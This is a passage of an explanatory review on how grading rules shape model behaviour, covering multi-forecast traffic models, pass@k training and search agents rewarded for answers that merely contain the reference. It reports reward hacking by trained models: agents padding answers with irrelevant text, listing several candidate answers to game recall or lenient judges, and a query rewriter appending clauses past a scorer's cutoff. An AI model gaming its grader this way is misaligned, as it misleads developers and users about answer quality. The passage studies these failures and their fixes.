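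Suppose 90 percent of cars at a junction go straight and 10 percent turn, and each group ends up spread evenly along its own stretch of road, with both stretches the same length. The network makes 100 forecasts. On either stretch, the typical distance from a real car to the nearest forecast is inversely proportional to the number of forecasts there. If the network matches the true frequencies, placing 90 forecasts straight ahead and 10 on the turn, its expected error is proportional to 0.9/90 + 0.1/10 = 0.020. With 75 and 25 forecasts it is 0.9/75 + 0.1/25 = 0.016, a fifth less. The error falls because moving some forecasts from the crowded stretch to the sparse one adds less error on the first than it removes on the second. The 75 to 25 split is the best one, because the error is lowest when forecasts are divided in proportion to the square roots of the frequencies, and the square roots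 of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1.

The proof generalizes this calculation. It divides the range of outcomes into narrow bins. A bin with true probability $p_b$ and model probability $q_b$ receives about $Nq_b$ forecasts, so the total loss is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_b \frac{p_b}{N q_b}.$$

Since the $q_b$ must sum to 1, the loss is lowest when $p_b/q_b^2$ is the same in every bin, so $q_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_b}$. Thiede and Brahma wrote out the argument only for one dimension, assuming a smooth true distribution on a finite range and an $N$ large enough to put many forecasts in every bin. They add that it holds in any dimension and for any distance, as long as the expected distance to the nearest forecast falls locally as $1/N$.

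### How the exponent depends on dimension

That condition is stricter than it may seem. On a line, twice as many forecasts halve the distance to the nearest one, but on a plane it takes four times as many. In $d$ dimensions the distance shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ forecasts. If the error is the distance raised to the power $a$, and $f$ and $q$ are the true and predicted densities, the loss is proportional to

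$$\int f(x)\, q(x)^{-a/d}\, dx, \quad \text{which is lowest when } q \propto f^{\,d/(d+a)}.$$

The same integral appears in quantization theory, which studies how best to represent a distribution by a limited number of points (*Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures*, 2024). *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (2007) credits Paul Zador with the result for independently drawn points and squared error. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) connects Zador's theorem, in which the exponent is $d/(d+2)$, to networks trained only on the closest of several guesses.

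The table gives the exponent for two error measures. The number in brackets is the share of forecasts that would go to the turn 10 percent of drivers take, if both options covered regions of equal size.

| Dimensions | Error = distance | Error = squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (25%) | 1/3 (32%) |
| 2 | 2/3 (19%) | 1/2 (25%) |
| 6 | 6/7 (13%) | 3/4 (16%) |
| 10 | 10/11 (12%) | 5/6 (14%) |

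The square root is thus a special case, and with enough forecasts the distortion fades as the dimension rises.

Thiede and Brahma's simulations agree with this formula in one dimension but not in ten. They drew 50,000 outcomes from a bell curve, raised the curve to various powers, and measured the loss for 256 forecasts drawn from each resulting distribution. The best exponent was 0.5, within the resolution of their search. In ten dimensions they were surprised to find it was again close to 0.5, even for small $N$, whereas the formula gives 0.91. Too few forecasts can't explain the difference, because by their own argument a smaller $N$ should raise the exponent (a network with only one forecast does best to place it in the middle). The formula follows from an established theorem, so the ten-dimensional measurement is more doubtful than the formula.

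### Tests on real traffic, and two corrections

A minimum of the loss matters only if training reaches it. Thiede and Brahma trained a small network with $N = 128$ on artificial data with two peaks. Training got stuck in poor solutions until they started with a small $N$ and raised it gradually. The distribution the network finally learned was visibly too wide. Squaring and rescaling it reduced its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the true distribution (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from 0.128 to 0.019.

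They propose two practical corrections. The first draws two forecasts, keeps one if they nearly coincide, and otherwise tries again. Two draws land in the same small region with probability $q_b^2$, which undoes the square root. At the junction, 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.5625 and 0.0625, or 9 to 1. This method is practical only in low dimensions, since two long paths almost never coincide. The second correction estimates the predicted density of positions at each time step separately, raises it to a power, and picks the power that makes the real positions most probable.

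They applied the second correction to 45 minutes of recorded traffic on about half a kilometer of the I-80 highway, with 100 forecasts of the next 4.8 seconds. The best single power for all three time steps was 2.00, as the square-root result predicts. On test data, the average log likelihood of the real positions rose at every time step, from −5.50 to −5.12 at the last. But a path of three positions has six coordinates, and the general formula for six dimensions gives a power of only 7/6. Cars on a highway may differ mainly in speed, which would make the problem nearly one-dimensional. The method also corrects excess spread from any source, so the match with 2 is weaker evidence for the proof than it looks.

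Results for pedestrians were mixed. Social-GAN, a published model trained on the variety loss and another loss, improved at the first two time steps with powers of 2.50 and 1.63. At the third step, the best power was below 1, so sharpening made the forecasts worse.

Many papers also used the minimum over N to compare models. Thiede and Brahma object that this favors overly wide distributions, especially if only one of the models was trained on it, and advise reporting the log likelihood as well. Such distributions could make a self-driving car less safe, because a route planner that used them would overestimate the probability of rare maneuvers and underestimate that of common ones.

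### Pass@k and its best policy

Answers in mathematics and programming are usually either right or wrong, so the best of several attempts can be scored more simply with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Brooker (2026) calls the metric exponentially forgiving. Rolling a particular number on a 20-sided die succeeds 5 percent of the time, but its pass@25 is 72 percent and its pass@100 is 99.4 percent.

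Consider again the model that gives the answers A, B and C accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let $p_i$ be the probability that answer $i$ is right, and $q_i$ the share of attempts in which the policy gives it. All $k$ attempts miss answer $i$ with probability $(1-q_i)^k$, so

$$\text{expected pass@k} = 1 - \sum_i p_i (1-q_i)^k.$$

At the maximum, a little extra probability must be worth the same for every answer in use, so $p_i(1-q_i)^{k-1}$ is equal for all of them. (If this would give an answer a negative share, the best policy never uses it.) For $k=2$ the condition becomes $1-q_i = c/p_i$ for some constant $c$. The three shares sum to 1, so the three values of $1-q_i$ sum to 2, and

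$$c = \frac{2}{1/0.5 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.2} \approx 0.194.$$

The best policy for two attempts therefore answers A about 61 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 3 percent. A policy that always answers A has a pass@k of 0.50 for every $k$, because its attempts are all the same.

| Attempts $k$ | A | B | C | Single-try accuracy | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 61% | 35% | 3% | 0.42 | 0.61 |
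| 4 | 44% | 33% | 23% | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 38% | 33% | 29% | 0.35 | 0.96 |

With eight attempts, the best policy is close to picking at random among the three answers. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It gives an upper limit on the probability that the best policy can assign to its most likely answer, and this limit falls as the number of attempts grows.

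This kind of hedging is inefficient because the attempts are independent. With $k=2$, the best policy gives the same answer twice about half the time. If it could coordinate its attempts, as *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) allows, or put both answers in one response, it would always submit A and B and score 0.80.

The best policy also keeps the answers in their original order, much as squaring a traffic forecast would. A user who draws many answers and takes the most common one will still get A, and be right half the time. Finding the most common answer gets harder as $k$ grows, since at $k=8$ it takes many draws to tell 38 percent from 33.

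### Why one problem gains and another loses

On a single problem, pass@k and single-try accuracy (pass@1) don't conflict, because both rise with the chance of giving the right answer. They conflict in the example because the model can't distinguish problems whose answer is A from those whose answer is B or C, so it gives the same probabilities to the answers on all of them. Chen, Raventós and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two problems. One model puts all its probability on the right answer to the first problem and on a wrong answer to the second, so it scores 50 percent however many attempts it gets. Another gives the right answer to each problem a probability of 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10 percent, but its pass@k is higher than the first model's when k is 7 or more.

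Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, describe another source of conflict, which arises even if the model can tell the problems apart. The derivative of $1-(1-p)^k$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, so training on pass@k multiplies each problem's contribution to the gradient by that factor. For $k=8$ the factor is 3.8 if the model solves the problem 10 percent of the time, and less than a millionth if it solves it 90 percent of the time. Because all problems share the model's weights, a change that helps with hard problems can make the model slightly worse at easy ones. Pass@k training still makes such changes because the loss on the easy problems hardly counts.

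They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, on pass@8 for 500 steps in five runs. On 500 new competition-style problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 percent and pass@1 fell from 70.1 to 67.7 percent. They also compared the directions in which pass@1 and pass@8 would each change the weights. These agreed slightly at the start, but were opposed by step 125 and stayed opposed until the end.

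### How training on pass@k works

The idea of rewarding the best of several trials is older than its use in language models. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces it to ReMax, a method for simulators that can return to an earlier state, and credits Tang and colleagues with being the first to train language models on pass@k with reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is about training for the procedure people will use at deployment, when a model may get $k$ attempts.

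*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward in GRPO-style training. The policy makes, for example, 32 attempts at a problem, and the program randomly divides them into groups of $k$. Each attempt receives the best reward in its group, so a wrong attempt earns credit if it shares a group with a right one. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers then replaced the random grouping with a formula for the average over all possible groups.

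In that average, wrong attempts no longer gain credit from being grouped with right ones. The credits for one problem sum to zero, as in ordinary training, so the ratio of credit between right and wrong attempts stays the same and only the problem's weight changes. With 32 attempts, ordinary training puts the most weight on problems the model solves half the time, while pass@8 training puts the most on those it solves a quarter of the time.

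In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) credit each attempt with what it adds to a group. A right attempt counts only in groups where every other attempt is wrong. If 15 of 16 attempts are right, no attempt gets credit for $k=8$, because every group of eight contains at least seven right ones. Their method also works for scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests a program passes.

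### What the trained models gained and lost

The table compares training on pass@1 with training on pass@k for the same models. Walder and Karkhanis trained with $k=8$ and tested the models on competition mathematics, programming, and the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Chen, Qin and colleagues used a collection of logic and number puzzles and, for the last model, questions about images. Each cell gives two percentages, the first after pass@1 training and the second after pass@k training.

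| Model and task | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 → 20.7 | 37.1 → 42.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2 → 48.6 | 55.4 → 59.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7 → 35.8 | 55.1 → 65.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 → 63.6 | 71.1 → 76.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, grid puzzles | 2.0 → 26.7 | 8.2 → 44.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, grid puzzles | 3.3 → 29.7 | 8.0 → 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 12.9 → 17.9 | 21.3 → 29.8 |
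| Qwen2.5-32B, logic puzzles | 45.2 → 44.5 | 56.0 → 57.4 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, images | 63.7 → 63.0 | 78.9 → 80.0 |

In six of the nine rows, pass@k training lowered pass@1 by 0.7 to 3.8 points and raised pass@k by 1.1 to 10.5. Both rose in the other three, where ordinary training had made little progress. On the grid puzzles, Gemma2 had found a correct solution to only 12 percent of its training problems by the end of ordinary training, against 84 percent with pass@8 training. A model that never finds a correct solution has nothing to learn from, so in these cases more varied attempts improved pass@1 as well. But all of these models are small or well behind the current frontier, and the gains and losses may differ for stronger ones.

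The models' answers did become more varied. Chen, Qin and colleagues measured the share of different answers among a model's wrong attempts at maze problems. This share stayed level during ordinary training and grew during pass@k training. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, fell to a low value in ordinary training but remained fairly high under pass@k training and began to rise after 200 steps. The researchers also tested whether simply rewarding some wrong answers would work as well, by flipping the reward of 10, 30 or 50 percent of them at random. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse as the proportion grew.

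The same trade-off appears without reinforcement learning. Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to imitate reference answers to mathematics problems. Over four passes through the data, pass@1 rose from 4.4 to 7.4 percent while pass@256 fell from 65.2 to 44.5, because the model became very confident in answers that were mostly wrong. They changed the training objective so that an example stops counting once the model gives its answer a probability of about $1/N$. With $N=64$, this raised pass@64 from 60.9 to 64.3 percent and lowered pass@1 from 9.9 to 7.8 for models that write out their reasoning. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a similar objective and describes it as a natural safeguard against overconfidence.

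### When the best attempt is the one that counts

The case for pass@k is strongest when a reliable checker will choose among the attempts. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so a hundred failed attempts use computing time but mislead nobody. Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained several theorem provers that spread their probability over different numbers of possible next steps, and combined their attempts. Together the provers solved 43.6 percent of a collection of formal mathematics problems called MiniF2F, compared with 39.5 percent for a conventionally trained prover given the same number of attempts. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) extends the argument to ordinary users, claiming that they typically ask several times and look through the responses for a good one.

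Brooker disagrees, arguing that users who try ten times and succeed once conclude that the product is bad, and that a task with many steps succeeds only if every step does. He makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. Barakat and colleagues add that many deployments lack the time or money for repeated attempts, or a verifier for every prompt. In the A/B/C example, someone who sees one answer from the policy trained for two attempts gets the right one 42 percent of the time instead of 50.

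An imperfect checker inflates pass@k further, since every attempt is another chance for a false positive. If a checker accepts 2 percent of wrong answers, independently of each other, then 16 wrong attempts have a 28 percent chance of including at least one that it accepts. Guessing also inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. Tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions gives a pass@8 of 99.6 percent. For this reason, *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies models that reason about patient records, uses a stricter version of the metric for tasks with a fixed set of labels.

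Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, accepts pass@k as a diagnostic of exploration but rejects it as a training objective. One difficulty is that if all the attempts at a problem fail, every group fails too and the reward provides no learning signal, so pass@k training can only amplify rare successes. Other methods can also keep a model's answers varied. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a method meant to preserve diversity among correct solutions, and reports higher pass@k than Pass@k Training on five mathematics benchmarks.

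Much of the loss in single-try accuracy seems avoidable if pass@k is used for only one stage of training. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switched to $k=1$. It had a higher pass@k than the ordinary model for every $k$ above 1, with no loss in pass@1. Chen, Qin and colleagues followed pass@k training with ordinary training, and their 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 30.8 percent on the logic puzzles, compared with 12.9 percent after ordinary training alone. On the cryptography puzzles, one of seven categories, it scored 96.9 percent, compared with 1.2 percent after ordinary training alone. The 32-billion-parameter model had already reached 95.8 percent on those puzzles with ordinary training, and the extra stage raised its overall score by only 1.6 points.

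## Search agents rewarded for containing the right answer

A model doesn't need to spread its guesses over several attempts if the grader accepts a single answer that includes them all. The most direct evidence of how training on such a grader affects a model comes from search agents. A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results, searches again if needed, and then writes a final answer between two markers. During training, a program or a second model compares the text between the markers with a reference answer. Most of the questions have short answers, such as a name or a date. But the agent's answer can be any length, and the pages it has just read contain many other names and dates that it could include.

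### Five rewards for a short answer

Developers have used at least five rewards for this task. Exact match, which *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes as a typical reward for search agents, gives 1 only if the whole answer equals an accepted reference, as in *SQuAD*. Cover exact match, the "contains" rule, gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. Word-level recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 combines that share with precision. The fifth reward comes from a model that judges whether the answer is correct, given the question and the reference.

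Suppose the question is who directed the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, and the reference is "Ang Lee".

| Answer | Exact match | Cover exact match | Recall | F1 | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ang Lee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Director Ang Lee | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Ang Lee or Emma Thompson | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | depends on its instructions |
| Spike Lee | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

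Text added before or after an answer cannot lower its cover exact match or its recall. Recall is more lenient because the matching words don't have to be next to each other, so even "Spike Lee" earns half the reward. Exact match scores the hedge in the third row as wrong, but also the answer in the second row, where the extra word is harmless.

### Recall, a length penalty and a judge

*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan et al., 2025) compared three training rewards: word-level recall, recall with a penalty for long answers, and a model judge. Its agents first learned to fill gaps in Wikipedia passages by searching for the missing names, dates and terms, and then to answer questions that need facts from several documents. Half of the reward was for using the required format and half for the answer. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

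A 7-billion-parameter model trained with recall as the answer reward learned to make its answers much longer by adding a lot of irrelevant information. Its recall score did not reveal this problem, but a model judge rated its answers well below those of models trained on the other rewards.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length. If $|y|$ is the length of the answer, $|r|$ the length of the reference, and TR the word-level recall, the new reward was

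$$R = TR - 0.2 \times \min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{|y|}{8\,|r|},\; 0\right),\; 4\right).$$

An answer can be up to eight times as long as the reference without penalty. Each doubling beyond that adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to 0.8 for answers at least 128 times as long as the reference. Answers became substantially shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the model could still exploit the reward by listing several candidate answers within the length limit.

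The formula makes this unsurprising. Suppose the reference is one word and the model has ten equally likely candidates. Naming one scores 0.1 on average, and naming eight scores 0.8 with no penalty. Naming all ten incurs a penalty of only 0.06 and scores 0.94. The penalty removes the incentive to write pages of text, but the formula still rewards listing candidates, which is a more efficient way to include the right answer. Even a page of text scores at least 0.2 if it contains every word of the reference, while a short wrong answer with no matching words scores 0.

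For the third reward, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each answer correct or incorrect. The resulting agent scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained on recall and 19.48 points higher than the one with the length penalty. A Qwen 72B judge also produced these scores, which favors the agent trained on such a judge's verdicts, and some of the gap may reflect its adaptation to the judge's preferences. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the other agents' answers were described as stuffed with irrelevant text or lists of candidates. The paper doesn't report how often the model listed candidates, so the size of that problem is less certain than its existence.

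Wu and colleagues adopted the judge for the rest of their training. But their main results still use word-level recall as the test metric, so some of the differences between systems there could be due to answer length.

A length limit had a similar effect in a commercial search system. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites queries for a video search engine. The reward rose with the new query's relevance to videos that users had clicked and fell with its relevance to videos they had ignored. In an early pilot, the model learned to append clauses that named several things the user might have meant. The program that scored relevance slightly favored queries that shared more words with a video. Clicked videos also tended to cover more topics than ignored ones, so broader queries raised the relevance scores of clicked videos more than those of ignored videos.

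The scoring program read each query only up to a maximum length, so anything after that point cost nothing. The developers responded with two penalties. One lowers the reward when the scoring program has to cut a query off. The other multiplies the reward by

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{target length}}{\text{actual length}},\; 1\right)^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, this has the same form as the factor that discouraged surplus boxes in VLM-R1. It takes effect as soon as a query exceeds the target, so it leaves less room for a list than a penalty that begins at eight times the length of the reference.

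### Long answers under a reward called exact match

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, report similar behavior under a different reward. They trained agents with a language model that imitated a search engine, which avoided the cost of real searches. In preliminary experiments with exact match as the reward, the agent tended to write excessively long answers to increase the chance of including the correct one. The researchers called this reward hacking, meaning that the trained reward rises while the quality it stands for does not.

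Exact match as usually defined can't reward this, because a long answer that includes the reference is not equal to it. The paper uses the usual definition when it describes its tests, but the reward in the preliminary experiments was most likely cover exact match. If the reward did compare the whole answer, long answers would have earned nothing and training would have discouraged them, so their length must have had some other cause. Later agents trained on whole-answer exact match write very short answers, which supports the first explanation. The paper gives no lengths or scores for the preliminary runs, so its remark is weaker evidence than the experiment in *MaskSearch*.

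Sun and colleagues switched to F1 for all the agents they trained, then tested them with exact match. This is a useful check because an agent that had learned to pad its answers under F1 would have done badly on the test.

### The disagreement over F1

F1 became a common reward for search agents, but researchers disagree about whether it works better than exact match. In R1-Searcher, an agent with 7 billion parameters, F1 raised average performance by up to 52.6 percent over exact match. A year later, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that exact match worked better for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Later that year, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) found that F1 worked better for a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

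The table gives each trained model's average exact-match score on the same seven question sets. In the last column, the reward was F1 with an additional term. Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. Jayadas and colleagues instead gave 0.1 to an attempt in the correct format whose answer shared no words with the reference.

| Model | Trained on exact match | Trained on F1 | Trained on F1 with an extra term |
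|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (Xu and colleagues) | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
| 3 billion (Xu and colleagues) | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
| 0.8 billion (Jayadas and colleagues) | 0.271 | 0.305 | 0.307 |

At first sight, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that F1's leniency is to blame. Over the first 250 training steps, answers averaged 2.85 in length under F1 and 2.42 under exact match. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on exact match also did better when tested with F1, scoring 0.496 against 0.471 for the model trained on F1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tendency toward longer answers hurt performance.

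The paper's analysis of the failed runs gives a different reason. When the score under F1 collapsed, the agent answered far fewer questions, but the accuracy of the answers it did give stayed fairly stable. Penalties for not searching and not answering prevented the collapse and lifted F1 above exact match, even though they put no limit on length, so the longer answers were probably not the main problem. The comparison with exact match is slightly unfair, because the tables include no exact-match run with the same penalties.

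Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing answer and a wrong one both earning zero, which gives the agent no reason to make the effort of answering. But the same is true of exact match, which gives zero to more answers than F1 does, so this doesn't explain why only the F1 runs collapsed.

Jayadas and colleagues trained three models on each reward, with the same data and settings, and compared them over the first 180 steps. The models trained on exact match scored lowest in all three sets of runs. On questions that needed several facts, they failed to finish 22.8 percent of their attempts, compared with 12.7 percent for plain F1 and 5.0 percent for F1 with the extra term. But among attempts that finished after two searches, the models trained on exact match were the most accurate, with 38.6 percent correct, compared with 37.8 percent for plain F1 and 34.1 percent for F1 with the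 extra term.

The researchers suggest that exact match gave the small model too little to learn from. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts, here five, earn the same reward. Early in training, fewer than 5 percent of attempts matched the reference exactly, so all five failed on at least 77 percent of questions. F1 can still give those failures different rewards, because some share more words with the reference than others. Jayadas and colleagues did not record how often all five rewards were equal, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. A larger group of attempts might have solved the problem without a more generous reward.

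The three experiments differ in more than model size. Xu and colleagues trained on two collections of questions using PPO, which is older than GRPO and trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Jayadas and colleagues trained only on MuSiQue, a difficult collection whose questions need two to four steps. They point out that the R1-Searcher comparison used a single run for each reward. Their own evidence is limited too, because exact match would come last in all three sets of runs one time in 27 even if the reward made no difference. When they allowed longer training, it came last in only two. They conclude that F1 loses when the agent stops answering, and that nobody yet knows what triggers this.

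The dispute is therefore mostly about whether agents deliver an answer at all, and it provides little evidence on whether F1 teaches them to hedge. The earlier calculations showed that F1 can favor naming a second candidate when a model is uncertain, but neither research team counted answers that named more than one. Jayadas and colleagues did measure how often the reference appeared anywhere in a test answer. Subtracting the exact match rate from that figure gives the share of answers that contain the reference plus something else, which was 2.9 percent for the models trained on exact match, 4.6 percent for F1 with the extra term, and 6.5 percent for plain F1. Training on F1 thus seems to have encouraged additional words. Some of these answers may have been hedges, but others may have been as harmless as "director Ang Lee". Even if all of them were hedges, they would be far less common than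 the padding under recall seems to have been.

### Why developers moved to judges

Word overlap is a poor measure of correctness even for an answer that names one candidate. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The wrong date "June 3, 1943" gets an F1 of 0.67 when the reference is "2 June 1943". The correct answer "Trojans" gets an F1 of 0 when the question asks which side the god Ares took and the reference is "the Trojan side".

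The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter agent with F1 as the reward and another with the verdicts of a cheap model judge, with three runs for each. The agent trained on the judge's verdicts performed much better. A stronger model from the same family as the training judge scored the tests, which again may favor that agent. The researchers checked 100 of the stronger model's decisions by hand and found strong agreement with their own.

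The two judges agreed on 97.62 percent of 1,176 answers. The researchers found that the training judge had been too lenient in only 4 of the 28 disagreements. This offers some reassurance about the sample, but not about answers that become common only during training. A judge's general reliability also doesn't settle how it should treat a list that includes the right answer, since that depends on what the developer wants.

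### Instructions about lists

Wu and colleagues instructed their reward model to mark an answer incorrect if, among other reasons, it contradicts the reference or gives multiple answers. The prompt includes examples of correct and incorrect answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. One incorrect example contains both right names but adds others, including Susan and Einstein. If a question has several parts, such as one asking for the original members of the Beatles, the agent gets no credit unless every part is right.

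This works much like the grader that takes the worst reading of an answer, since one incompatible name fails it. But the prompt accepts vague statements and guesses. An answer that names Malia and Sasha counts as correct even if the writer adds that they aren't sure and need to confirm. Such a disclaimer doesn't change the grade, so a wrong name with a disclaimer is still wrong. The prompt thus distinguishes doubt about one answer from giving several answers, which a check for matching words can't do.

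These instructions complicate the result in *MaskSearch*. Unlike the other two rewards, the judge could recognize equivalent wordings and was also told to reject lists, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The same paper contains a much shorter judge prompt, used to select training examples, which only tells the judge to check whether the response is correct given the reference. That prompt doesn't specify how to grade an answer like "Ang Lee or Emma Thompson". Replacing a word-matching program with a model judge may therefore not be enough to stop enumeration.

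*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test for agents that research questions on the web, reports such answers separately. An answer is fully correct only if it includes every correct item and no incorrect ones. An answer with every correct item and some wrong ones is labeled "Correct with Extraneous Answers". One example is "Brazil and Italy", which names the runner-up as well as the winner. The main score is F1, computed over whole answers instead of words, so "Brazil and Italy" has recall 1, precision 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. Counting these answers separately shows how often an agent gets credit by naming too much, which F1 alone would not reveal.

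Two training rewards from later in 2026 handle the problem differently. *GRASP* (2026) still uses word-level F1 but counts only the last marked answer, and it caps the answer reward at 0.25 if there are more than ten sets of answer markers. Marking many answers in succession therefore doesn't help the agent. It can still put several candidates inside the last pair of markers, where only F1's precision component penalizes them.

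*LexiHorizon* (2026) uses a model judge that gives each answer a grade of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. An answer that is only "minimally correct" earns 0.25. The agent can earn a bonus for searching more, but only if its answer scores above 0, so it can't collect the bonus by making many searches and then giving a worthless answer.

Partial credit gives a small model more to learn from than a strict yes or no, but it can make lists worthwhile again. For the model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, naming only A scores 0.5 on average. If the judge gives 0.5 to any list that includes the right answer, naming all three scores the same. If the judge gives 0.75, the list scores higher. In general, a list that is certain to include the right answer beats a single guess whenever the list's grade is higher than the probability that the model's best guess is right. On hard questions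 that probability may be very low, so even a grade of 0.25 could be enough. A developer who wants both partial credit and a single answer has to tell the judge to give lists of incompatible candidates a zero.

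## Padded explanations under a grader whose errors are known exactly

In some of the experiments with search agents, a model judge scored the results and may have favored agents trained on a similar judge's verdicts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing a task where a program can compute every output's correct score. They corrupt the score in several ways, train a model on each corrupted version, and measure how much worse the model gets.

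The task is to explain access decisions. Some developers put access rules between an AI agent and its tools so that the agent can't, for example, email passwords to strangers. When the rules block a request, the log should list the facts that led to the decision and nothing else.

### Every sufficient reason for a decision

A request has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. Each feature has a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if every request with the same values for those features gets the same decision. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

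A companion paper, *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), describes an analyst's unauthenticated session that tries to email personal data and credentials to a public website. The stated intent is destructive, and the session already has two violations. The request is blocked, but the only minimal sufficient reason for the block is the combination of the tool, the target domain and the presence of credentials. The violations would have mattered only if the request had asked for administrator access.

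The program finds these reasons by brute force. It stores the decision for every possible request. To test a set of features, it holds their values fixed and checks whether every request that shares those values gets the same decision. It goes through the 1,024 possible sets from the smallest up, skipping any that contain a reason it has already found. Under the companion paper's rules, 52 percent of requests have more than one minimal reason.

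In the training experiments, the model sees the request, the rules and the decision, and writes an explanation of two to four sentences. Another program recognizes phrases that refer to each feature and returns the set of features the explanation cites.

### An exact reward that still takes a maximum

Let $E$ be the set of cited features, $M$ the collection of minimal reasons, and $U$ all the features that occur in at least one of them. The exact reward is the F1 of

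$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_{m \in M} \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|},$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Recall $R$ uses the minimal reason that best matches the explanation, so even the exact reward is lenient in one respect. Precision $P$ is lenient too, since it penalizes only features that occur in no minimal reason. If {A, B} and {C, D} are both minimal reasons, citing A, B and C earns full marks, although C alone explains nothing. Recall takes its maximum over a fixed list of correct reasons, much like *SQuAD*'s list of accepted answers. But an explanation can match in part, unlike an answer scored by exact match, and only precision penalizes the extra features.

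Arunkumar and colleagues built seven degraded versions of this reward. The recall-only version keeps the maximum and drops precision. The sufficiency version takes all possible requests that share the cited values and scores the proportion that get the same decision. The outcome-only version checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. Two others keep the exact formula but make errors in identifying the cited features. One flips each feature between cited and uncited with a fixed probability, and the other uses a language model, Claude Haiku, to identify the cited features.

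The table applies four of the rewards to the blocked email, ignoring the penalties.

| Features cited | Exact | Sufficiency | Recall only | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, domain, credentials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool, domain | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Tool, domain, credentials, intent, violations | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.46 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.71 means the rules block 71 percent of requests with that tool and domain. Once the cited set is sufficient, adding features can't lower its score under the sufficiency or recall-only reward. A model that can't identify which features matter can therefore get the full score by citing them all.

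### Auditing a reward without a model

Before training, the researchers tested each reward on texts generated from templates, so they knew exactly which features each text cited. For each of 60 requests, they generated six explanations: a faithful one, one with half the reason, one that cited all ten features, one that cited only irrelevant features, one with no reasons, and one with the wrong decision.

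Selection error is the probability that a degraded reward scores the worse of two texts higher when their exact scores differ, with ties counting as half an error. In the table above, for instance, the exact reward ranks the explanation that cites only the tool and domain above the one that cites everything, and the sufficiency reward ranks them the other way round. The audit also records the signed gap, the average of the degraded score minus the exact score. A reward is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if its gap is negative.

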